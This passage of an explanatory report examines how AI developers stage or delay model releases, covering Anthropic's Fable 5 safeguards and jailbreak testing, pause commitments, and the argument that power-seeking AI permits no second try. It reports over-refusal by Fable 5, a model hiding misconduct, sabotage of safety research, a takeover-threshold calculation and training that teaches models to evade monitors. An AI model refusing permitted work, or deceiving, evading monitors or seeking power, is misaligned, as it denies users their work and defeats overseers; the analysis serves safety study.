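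The best public evidence of improvement comes from an internal test. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get a model to complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could back up whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic found that the first version of its safeguards was weak against a persistent attacker, and made later versions much stronger. But a developer can run this test without releasing anything. Real traffic may also have helped, for example by showing which harmless requests the filters were blocking, but Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell.

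### The launch of Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on June 9, nine weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. It has the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs only in its safeguards. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for signs of hacking. Anything suspicious goes to a safety classifier, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have arranged for a substitute. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building competing models.

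Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. But nearly all of those hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. In a public competition run with Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one fairly simple task. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition against Fable 5 itself succeeded.

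Anthropic cautioned that participants could not use highly automated tools or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. It also noted that the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were not identical to Fable's, because a probe has to be trained on the model whose activity it reads.

UK AISI tested the final safeguards and made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete one. They were still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became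 public.

The launch therefore still relied on fixing problems after release. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked. It aims to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks said in SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* that the dangerous abilities remain in the model, so he thinks of safeguards as "speed bumps rather than barricades" that determined attackers will eventually get past. Anthropic later had to suspend Fable 5 temporarily.

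Caution also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told reporters that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Early data showed that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average includes many people whose work has nothing to do with security or biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had trouble evaluating the model because of the handovers, which reached 100% on one programming benchmark. An IBM security researcher complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post. Anthropic had had almost eight weeks with Opus 4.7 to learn where its filters were too strict, but it chose to widen the safety margin for Fable 5 and narrow it later.

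### Trusted access

Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid because a classifier has access to a person's request but usually not to their identity. A security consultant testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may send the same requests. Anthropic explains that the two differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A developer can address this by checking people's identity and giving approved users a model with fewer restrictions.

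Trusted-access programmes allow this kind of limited use. When Fable 5 came out, Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, which answers the hacking requests that Fable 5 does not. A week earlier, Anthropic had admitted about 150 more organisations to the project, subject to security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the restrictions on biology but keep those on hacking. In October 2026 the company reorganised its Cyber Verification Program, replacing a single level of access with three tiers for security professionals. Glasswing's members belong to one of these tiers.

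OpenAI has a comparable system. It gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access and planned to reserve the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A head start of only days may reveal an obvious fault, but it leaves little time to diagnose a subtle one, fix it and test the fix. The lasting restriction on hacking abilities probably improves safety more than the head start does.

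### What small groups miss

Vetted partners are a poor test of how attackers will behave, because they have contracts and reputations to protect and want the model to work. Developers try to compensate by paying outsiders to attack the safeguards, as Anthropic did. But these testers work to a deadline and usually stop when their contract ends, while criminals can continue for as long as the reward is worth the effort.

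Small groups of users are also unlikely to encounter rare failures. When Anthropic monitored early versions of Mythos Preview, it found clear attempts by the model to cover up misconduct in fewer than one in a million sessions with the company's coding agent. Even at a rate of one in a million, a pilot would need about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A large developer's own staff, running agents all day, may get much closer to that number than a few dozen partners could.

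There is therefore a strong case for starting with internal use, but this exposes the developer's most sensitive systems to a model that nobody yet understands well. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined ways a misaligned model could do lasting harm from inside the company, such as quietly doing poor work on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or tampering with the data used to train its successors. Anthropic judged the risk very low for this model, but keeping the model away from customers would not prevent such harm.

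A developer may also guard a restricted version less carefully because it trusts the people who use it. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on 133 million contractor conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights another case from the company's August 2026 disclosures, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it has no plans to release. Internal use of such a model is no longer a first stage before wider release, and outsiders learn only what the developer decides to tell them.

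## The case for delaying release

A developer can also keep a finished model from everyone outside the company until it has enough evidence that the model is safe, however long that takes. Supporters of delay argue that releasing a model too early may cause harm that the developer cannot undo, while an unnecessary delay loses time and money but still lets the developer release the model later. Brundage worried that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless somebody proved imminent danger. Supporters want the opposite rule, under which a developer has to wait if it cannot tell whether a model is dangerous.

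### Three kinds of delay

With a fixed waiting period, the developer holds the model back for a set time, regardless of test results. For example, in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for a 30-day review before release. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to a fixed period, and defenders can plan around it. But its length doesn't depend on the model's condition, so thirty days may be far more than a harmless update needs and not nearly enough to diagnose a fault that takes two months to understand.

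A conditional wait lasts until the model passes a stated test. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was conditional. If the test measures the right thing, a conditional wait lasts as long as the problem does. But a developer that sets its own standard can lower it when waiting becomes expensive.

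A developer can keep training more capable models while it delays a release. If it holds a model back for three months but trains the successor on the original schedule, it has three months less to learn from public use before the successor is ready. The delay may therefore make it harder to fix safety problems before the next release.

A pause in training avoids this by holding back the successor too. It also limits the danger from models that only the developer's staff can use. OpenAI stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a much broader pause, in which all labs would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

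In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little about alignment by studying them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

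### What the time is for

Delaying a model's release provides no evidence about real-world use, because nobody is using the model yet. The delay improves safety only if somebody spends the time testing the model, fixing it or preparing for its release.

More testing brings diminishing returns. Suppose a developer runs 1 million simulated conversations a week and sees no failure. After the first week, three more weeks of testing would lower the upper limit on the failure rate only from about 3 in a million to about 0.75 in a million. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100 million would take 300 million conversations, or nearly six years of testing. If the released model handled 50 million conversations a day, users would reach that number in six days. The developer could shorten the wait by running more tests at once, but the result would still hold only for conversations like the simulated ones.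 Waiting therefore cannot prove that very rare failures will not happen.

Some evidence takes time to gather, no matter how many computers a developer has. Researchers can test whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon by watching people attempt related laboratory work with and without it. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive trial of this kind because its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer that was serious about delaying release until the evidence was in would hold back those models as well.

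Repair also takes time, but how long defenders need depends mostly on people outside the AI company. Further testing of Mythos Preview would not have helped open-source maintainers fix the hundreds of serious flaws that remained, because they needed more hours and more help. A company that wants to hold a model back until defenders are ready has to find out what is delaying them, and may have to pay to resolve it.

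### Models that nobody can recall

Delay matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because once other people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot replace them with an earlier version. It has to make all its corrections before publication.

In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June, Sam Altman delayed it until later in the summer, saying that the research team had made an unexpected advance. In July, he delayed it again for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and he did not know how long these would take.

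OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on August 5. It reported that it had tried to do what a malicious user might, by training the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the model fell short of the level that OpenAI's policy classed as high risk. The test was sensible because it examined what an attacker could make from the weights, as well as the model OpenAI was publishing. But it could not cover training methods that might be invented later, which would work on the copies people already have.

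OpenAI found that gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than open models from other developers, so a longer delay would have denied little extra capability to anyone who wanted to misuse such a model. Delaying a release protects people for longer when the model is much more capable than any already available to download.

Developers of open models object to the assumption that the original developer should settle safety questions. When the French company Mistral received a failing grade in a safety index, it replied that its customers can build in the controls their own work requires, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It added that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everybody. Customers can add safeguards to their own copies, but someone who wants to do harm can leave them out.

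### The cost of waiting alone

The main objection to delay is that a developer that waits alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each have a model that is not quite ready. If both wait, both models will be safer. But if only one waits, it loses customers and the other's model still reaches the public. Each company therefore does better commercially by releasing, whatever the other does, though both might prefer that neither released.

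The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

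Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but could not show that it was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

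The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are worse. It makes no such promise for a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when outsiders might most want someone to stop.

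The strength of the argument about rivals depends on the type of harm. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a second company's delay prevents little misuse, because criminals can use the competitor's model. But each misaligned model adds its own risk, including inside the company that runs it, so a developer that keeps such a model switched off removes that risk whatever its rivals do.

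The case for delay also depends on how far the developer is ahead of its competitors. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Eleven weeks later, a source told Axios that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Anthropic's lead let it withhold those abilities from the public for weeks while its partners repaired some of the software at risk.

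### The critics' reply

Loosening a commitment because others are racing can make them race harder. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development becomes a reason to weaken commitments further. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and it chose reviewers who share many of its concerns, but in Anthropic's case the company's own documents clearly show the change.

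On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of undercutting its safety pledges. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, argued that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). The signatories included Nobel laureates and even people who want AI to advance faster.

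The statement is an accusation about conduct, and the signatories did not test Anthropic's models. It also doesn't establish what would have happened if Anthropic had kept its promise and stopped alone. The critics' argument about trust is stronger. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to act on it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, which would give it less reason to say that other companies are setting the pace.

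### Attempts to slow down together

Developers who don't want to delay a release alone could agree to pause together. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They then study the danger and resume only when they have adequate precautions. This removes much of the commercial penalty for finding a problem, but only if every important developer joins and none cheats.

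On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", on which Willison counted 1,324 names. They wrote that industry and governments "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*), but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. They said the tools for a deliberate slowdown did not yet exist and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Fortune (2026), such tools would have to verify that a slowdown was really happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They would also have to address the common objection that a pause would give China the lead.

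Amodei endorsed the idea in September and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quickly supported him. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look much like a cartel, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that it is unclear whether competition law would allow one.

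Later that month, the leaders of several companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of safeguards, none of which limits how fast a company may go. At the signing, Trump presented the technology as a contest with one winner. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he had also called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

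By November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked him whether he would favour a pause that bound everyone. The answer would show how much of his opposition comes from concern about rivals. Thezvi also complained that the companies were not giving evaluators all the access they had promised. Without that access, no company can be confident that the others are slowing down.

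### The hold on GPT-5.6

While the companies discussed common rules, the US government was already delaying individual models. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon reported a jailbreak, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Government testers rejected Anthropic's first changes and demanded more, and the models returned on July 1, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Outside testers can therefore require more fixes than a developer considers sufficient. However, cybersecurity experts told the government that other leading models had the same weakness, and those stayed on sale.

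Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials wanted to be sure that a model with such strong hacking abilities had adequate safeguards. Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

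The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's model, and the company sent technical experts to Washington and scheduled the general release for July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies don't need permission and that any testing is voluntary (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

The hold gave the government two weeks to test GPT-5.6, but the model had no public standard to meet. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed something important or had only waited until officials were satisfied. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that such interventions could crash the American AI market, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A published test would make a hold more predictable for companies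 and more informative for everyone else.

### What users lose, and what else could protect them

Delay also withholds a model's benefits. Amodei has written that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a general slowdown would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. In cybersecurity, a delay may keep a tool from the people the delay is supposed to protect. The June export controls, for example, took Mythos 5 away from the security partners for whom Anthropic had released it. Staged access reduces this problem for large organisations, but the maintainer of a small open-source project may never be invited.

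AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restrictions burden the makers and users of a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it. The essay estimates that the most advanced AI abilities are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public. Keeping dangerous abilities from the public for longer would require increasingly strict controls, including limits on open-weight models. The essay therefore recommends investing in resilience, so that society can cope when those abilities spread. However, it acknowledges that good testing before release could give defenders more time.

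Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Societal resilience may not lack funding for much longer. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, although the more than 50 experts who contributed to that article could not agree on what AI resilience means. Since flaws from Project Glasswing remain unrepaired, some of the money could pay more people to fix the software that everyone relies on.

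Resilience and delay can support each other, since a few months' wait helps more if defenders have the staff to use it. Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and repair, such as a break-in at a company with good backups. It protects less against a misaligned model that is quietly corrupting its developer's own safety research, or against an attack so destructive that recovery is impossible.

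## The case that real-world lessons come too late for the worst failures

Whether a developer releases a model early, tries it on a small group or holds it back, it relies on somebody noticing a failure, recovering from it and correcting the model. Some researchers argue that this cannot work for the worst failures, because the first clear sign of trouble could be a disaster that leaves nobody able to correct anything. Their argument has six steps:

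1. People can learn from a failure only if they can see it, survive it and trace it to its cause.
2. At some point, AI systems will be able to take control from people permanently if they try.
3. Training may give a model aims that more power would help it achieve.
4. A competent model with such aims would behave well until it expected an attempt to seize power to succeed.
5. Good behaviour in a weak model is therefore poor evidence of what a much stronger one would do.
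6. The first time a failure would be decisive, developers will have to get the model right without having tested it under those conditions, and they will have no chance to correct a mistake.

The argument comes from several writers, who disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

### Seeing, surviving and tracing a failure

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that humanity will probably survive if this method works for AI, so safety research should focus on how it could fail.

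One of these is that nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines a person who asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works and he puts the plans online, but he never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test of an engine would have shown that decades of exhaust fumes damaged people's brains.

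Even an obvious failure may be too large to learn from. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. It was a terrible mistake, but physicists survived to correct their calculations before the next test.

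Four kinds of AI failure meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Failure | Visible? | Survivable? | Traceable? | What real use can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude chatbot | At once | Yes | Only roughly | The behaviour, after enough attempts |
| Jailbreak | Usually, if the developer monitors use | Usually | Yes, to a prompt that testers can replay | The safeguard, until attackers find another way |
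| Stolen weights | Perhaps not | Depends on the model's abilities | Sometimes | Security for the next model, but not the stolen copy |
| Concealed power-seeking aim | Not until the model acts | Not if it succeeds | Hardly | Nothing, unless somebody finds the aim first |

A developer can correct a rude chatbot without learning exactly what caused the rudeness. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened a reporter. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that programmers cannot find and change a misbehaving line of code in such a model. An automatic process has tuned the model's huge collection of numbers, and nobody quite understands how they produce a threat. But the developer can retrain or restrict the model, see whether the threats stop, and try again if they don't. When a failure is easy to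 see and does little harm, repeated attempts can make up for a poor understanding of its cause.

Developers can usually correct jailbreaks by finding the prompt in production traffic and changing the safeguard. But that fix might come too late if even one jailbreak has already helped someone make a deadly pathogen.

A developer cannot recall stolen weights any more than published ones, so it can only improve its security for the next model. It may not even know about the theft. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI risk, that security staff at AI companies assume China has probably broken in already and could take anything it wanted. This is hearsay, but it fits RAND's judgement that companies cannot currently keep out the most capable state hackers. The risk of theft also weakens the case for delaying a release. The AI safety researcher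 Paul Christiano, quoted in Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sees a good chance that a very powerful model would leak or be stolen while its developer was holding it back for safety reasons.

A model's hidden aim of gaining power is the hardest problem to correct. Users see only good behaviour until the model acts on that aim, and if it then gains power, nobody will be able to retrain it.

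### Why a model might seek power, and wait

Power-seeking means acquiring access, resources or influence beyond what a task allows. A model may seek power as a means to other aims, because money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any aim, and a model that has been switched off cannot pursue its aims. Korzekwa cites a 2021 mathematical result by Turner and colleagues that in many environments the best strategies tend to gather power, particularly if somebody could shut the agent down. This is a reason to look for power-seeking, but it does not establish that any particular model has the tendency, because trained models do not follow ideal strategies exactly and developers can try to give them aims that include accepting correction.

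In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn rewards. A system that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward, and therefore to block human control, if it can confidently do so. Cohen discusses several remedies, such as training the system to imitate people or to pursue only near-term rewards. All of them seem to make the system less capable, so a company racing its competitors has a reason not to use them.

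The condition that the system must be confident of success explains why it would wait. Suppose that a model assigns a value *V* to a successful takeover, *C* to continued cooperation and *F* to a failed attempt, after which people retrain it or shut it down. If an attempt would succeed with probability *p*, the model gains by trying only when

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*, or *p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

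With illustrative values of 100 for *V*, 20 for *C* and 0 for *F*, the threshold is 20%. A model with a 5% chance of success would cooperate throughout its testing and early use. A later model with the same aims and a 40% chance would try to take over. The developer would see a long record of good behaviour followed by a sudden change. Harsher penalties for failure, or better rewards for cooperation, would raise the threshold. But they would not deter a model that was almost certain to succeed, unless it valued cooperation at least as much as control.

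A power-seeking AI system would work against attempts to correct it, possibly with more skill than the people making them. Other dangerous technologies do not resist cleanup. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a crashed plane just sits there, and that nuclear contamination spreads without trying to. A power-seeking system would also seek influence that nobody had granted it, which is another reason Korzekwa considers product safety a poor model for AI.

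### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. In a passage that Carlsmith (2024) quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he accepted that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but wrote that once the more powerful systems are running, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He thought that people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

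In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) explains why he expects safe experiments to mislead. Any experiment that humanity is sure to survive must use an AI too weak to kill everyone, and an AI that reasons correctly will recognise that it is too weak. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a patient thief would repay the ten.

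He also draws on spaceflight, where engineers cannot reach a machine after launch. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapour had probably leaked and collected in the feed lines during 11 months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions exactly. The Viking 1 lander, by contrast, could receive software corrections, and it worked on Mars for six years. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and engineers could never send another. An AI developer would be in the same position if a bad update, or the model itself, disabled the means of correcting it.

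Carlsmith thinks the idea of a first critical try is less alarming by itself than it sounds. A sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since a deadly poison would leave no second chance, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They managed to land on the moon by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also needs the claim that weak AI systems are not similar enough to strong ones for this kind of practice to work.

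Much of the dispute is about how much developers can learn in advance. Christiano once complained that Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try with the claim that experiments beforehand can teach nothing about it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, one of his defenders answered that the question had always been whether people would learn *enough*. Another participant agreed that the disagreement was about how much people would learn, but thought the essay's historical analogies could not settle it. They show that a problem can stay hard despite experience, tests and good theory, but not how well lessons from one AI model apply to the next.

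One success would not end the danger, because developers would then build stronger systems. If each of 20 successive systems carried an independent 2% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If the risk started at 2% and halved with each system, the total would stay below 4% however many systems followed. Developers would have to learn fast enough to keep reducing the risk with each new system.

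### Training that hides the problem

When a developer corrects the faults it can see, it may make the remaining ones harder to see. Wentworth compares this to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and it fails silently. He sees the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to behave in ways that people rate highly, because it also rewards faults that the raters overlook. Korzekwa gives an early example from OpenAI, in which a simulated robot trained with human feedback to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

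Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when breaking a rule still increases reward after an imperfect monitor's penalties, training can favour violations that the monitor misses.

Suppose a developer catches a model copying files it shouldn't, and trains it until the monitor detects no more copying. The model may have lost whatever aim led it to copy the files, or it may have learned which kinds of copying the monitor detects. The monitor's record would be clean in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer needs evidence that wasn't used in the training, such as a second monitor whose reports never affected the model's rewards. Wentworth accepts that this kind of training does fix some problems in the short run.

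### Gradual progress

Many critics of the first-critical-try argument expect, as OpenAI does, that progress will be gradual, which would give developers many chances to align models before any of them could overpower humanity. Carlsmith uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to kill or disempower all humans. He thinks people could plausibly prevent any single AI from ever having it by keeping power widely distributed and steadily improving defensive technology. A model that tried to seize power alone would then fail, and people could learn from the attempt.

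A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the AI would also face a critical try. It could not rehearse taking over the real world, just as people could not rehearse stopping it, and a failed attempt would expose it. Another reader replied that to win a war, one side needs only to make fewer mistakes than the other, and doubted that people would respond to a failed attempt by permanently preventing later ones.

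Even gradual progress can be too fast if the danger grows more quickly than people can respond. Yudkowsky notes that in 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest one battalion after another, but France had no time to extend its fortifications after seeing the first. If a developer needs six months to understand a fault and its models become decisively more powerful in four, it helps little that they improved a bit every week.

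People may also need other AIs to keep any one AI in check. They might need one superhuman system to defend against hacking by another, and more to supervise work that people can no longer follow. Carlsmith therefore thinks a group of AI systems will probably be able to take over eventually if they coordinate. They wouldn't necessarily have to plan it together, because a war or natural disaster could make power-seeking worthwhile for many systems at once, or one system's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. If separate attempts came months apart, people would have more time to contain each one. Carlsmith suggests denying AI systems the means to coordinate, though he expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems. He also suggests leaving part of the defence to people and to tools that do not act on their own.

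A commenter on Carlsmith's essay distrusted all such predictions from pure reasoning and wanted researchers to study existing models instead. The commenter argued that someone in the 1950s, told that people would rely on an AI in their phones for directions, might have thought it could easily take over the world. Yet nobody fears that Apple's Siri will coordinate to send everyone the wrong way. This is a fair warning against confident forecasts, but Siri is safe largely because it cannot plan or coordinate, and developers are now building agents that can do some of both.

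### Early warnings and laboratory studies

The AI researcher Sam Marks, quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, argued that models may start trying to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give developers some chances to correct the behaviour. For instance, a model might overestimate its chance of success and act too soon. Another participant thought that developers could study a form of misalignment if it appears early, and that if it appears late, they could first use models without it to do a great deal of safety research.

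But a warning helps only if someone recognises it. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* expects some warning signs, but says that they could easily be confusing and ambiguous, and that companies have strong incentives to build and release models quickly. Christiano treats the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face as a warning sign. When a model misbehaves clumsily, its developer also has to remove the cause, because if it removes only the clumsiness, the next attempt will be harder to detect. Before the developer hands safety research to models that seem free of a fault, it has to know that they aren't just hiding the fault better.

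Developers can reduce misbehaviour they can measure. In a Gray Swan benchmark of reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models had rates in double figures, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The low rates are encouraging for ordinary cheating, but they are weaker evidence about a model that waits to misbehave until it has an opportunity no benchmark can offer.

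Researchers can also create the problem on purpose by training a small model to pursue a hidden aim, then testing whether colleagues can find the aim and whether further training removes it. They know what aim they put in, and the model is too weak to do much harm, so the experiment meets all three conditions for learning from failure. Methods of reading a model's internal activity might also reveal a dangerous aim before the model acts on it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay placed much of his remaining hope in such methods because they could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one.

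However, an aim that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find or remove than one that develops during ordinary training. A method that works on a small model may also fail on one that can work around it. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

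How much this concern matters depends on the kind of misalignment training produces. Developers may have only one try if training produces models that secretly plan to seize power, but they can survive many failures and learn from them if the models merely cheat at their tasks.

### Christiano's three-year warning

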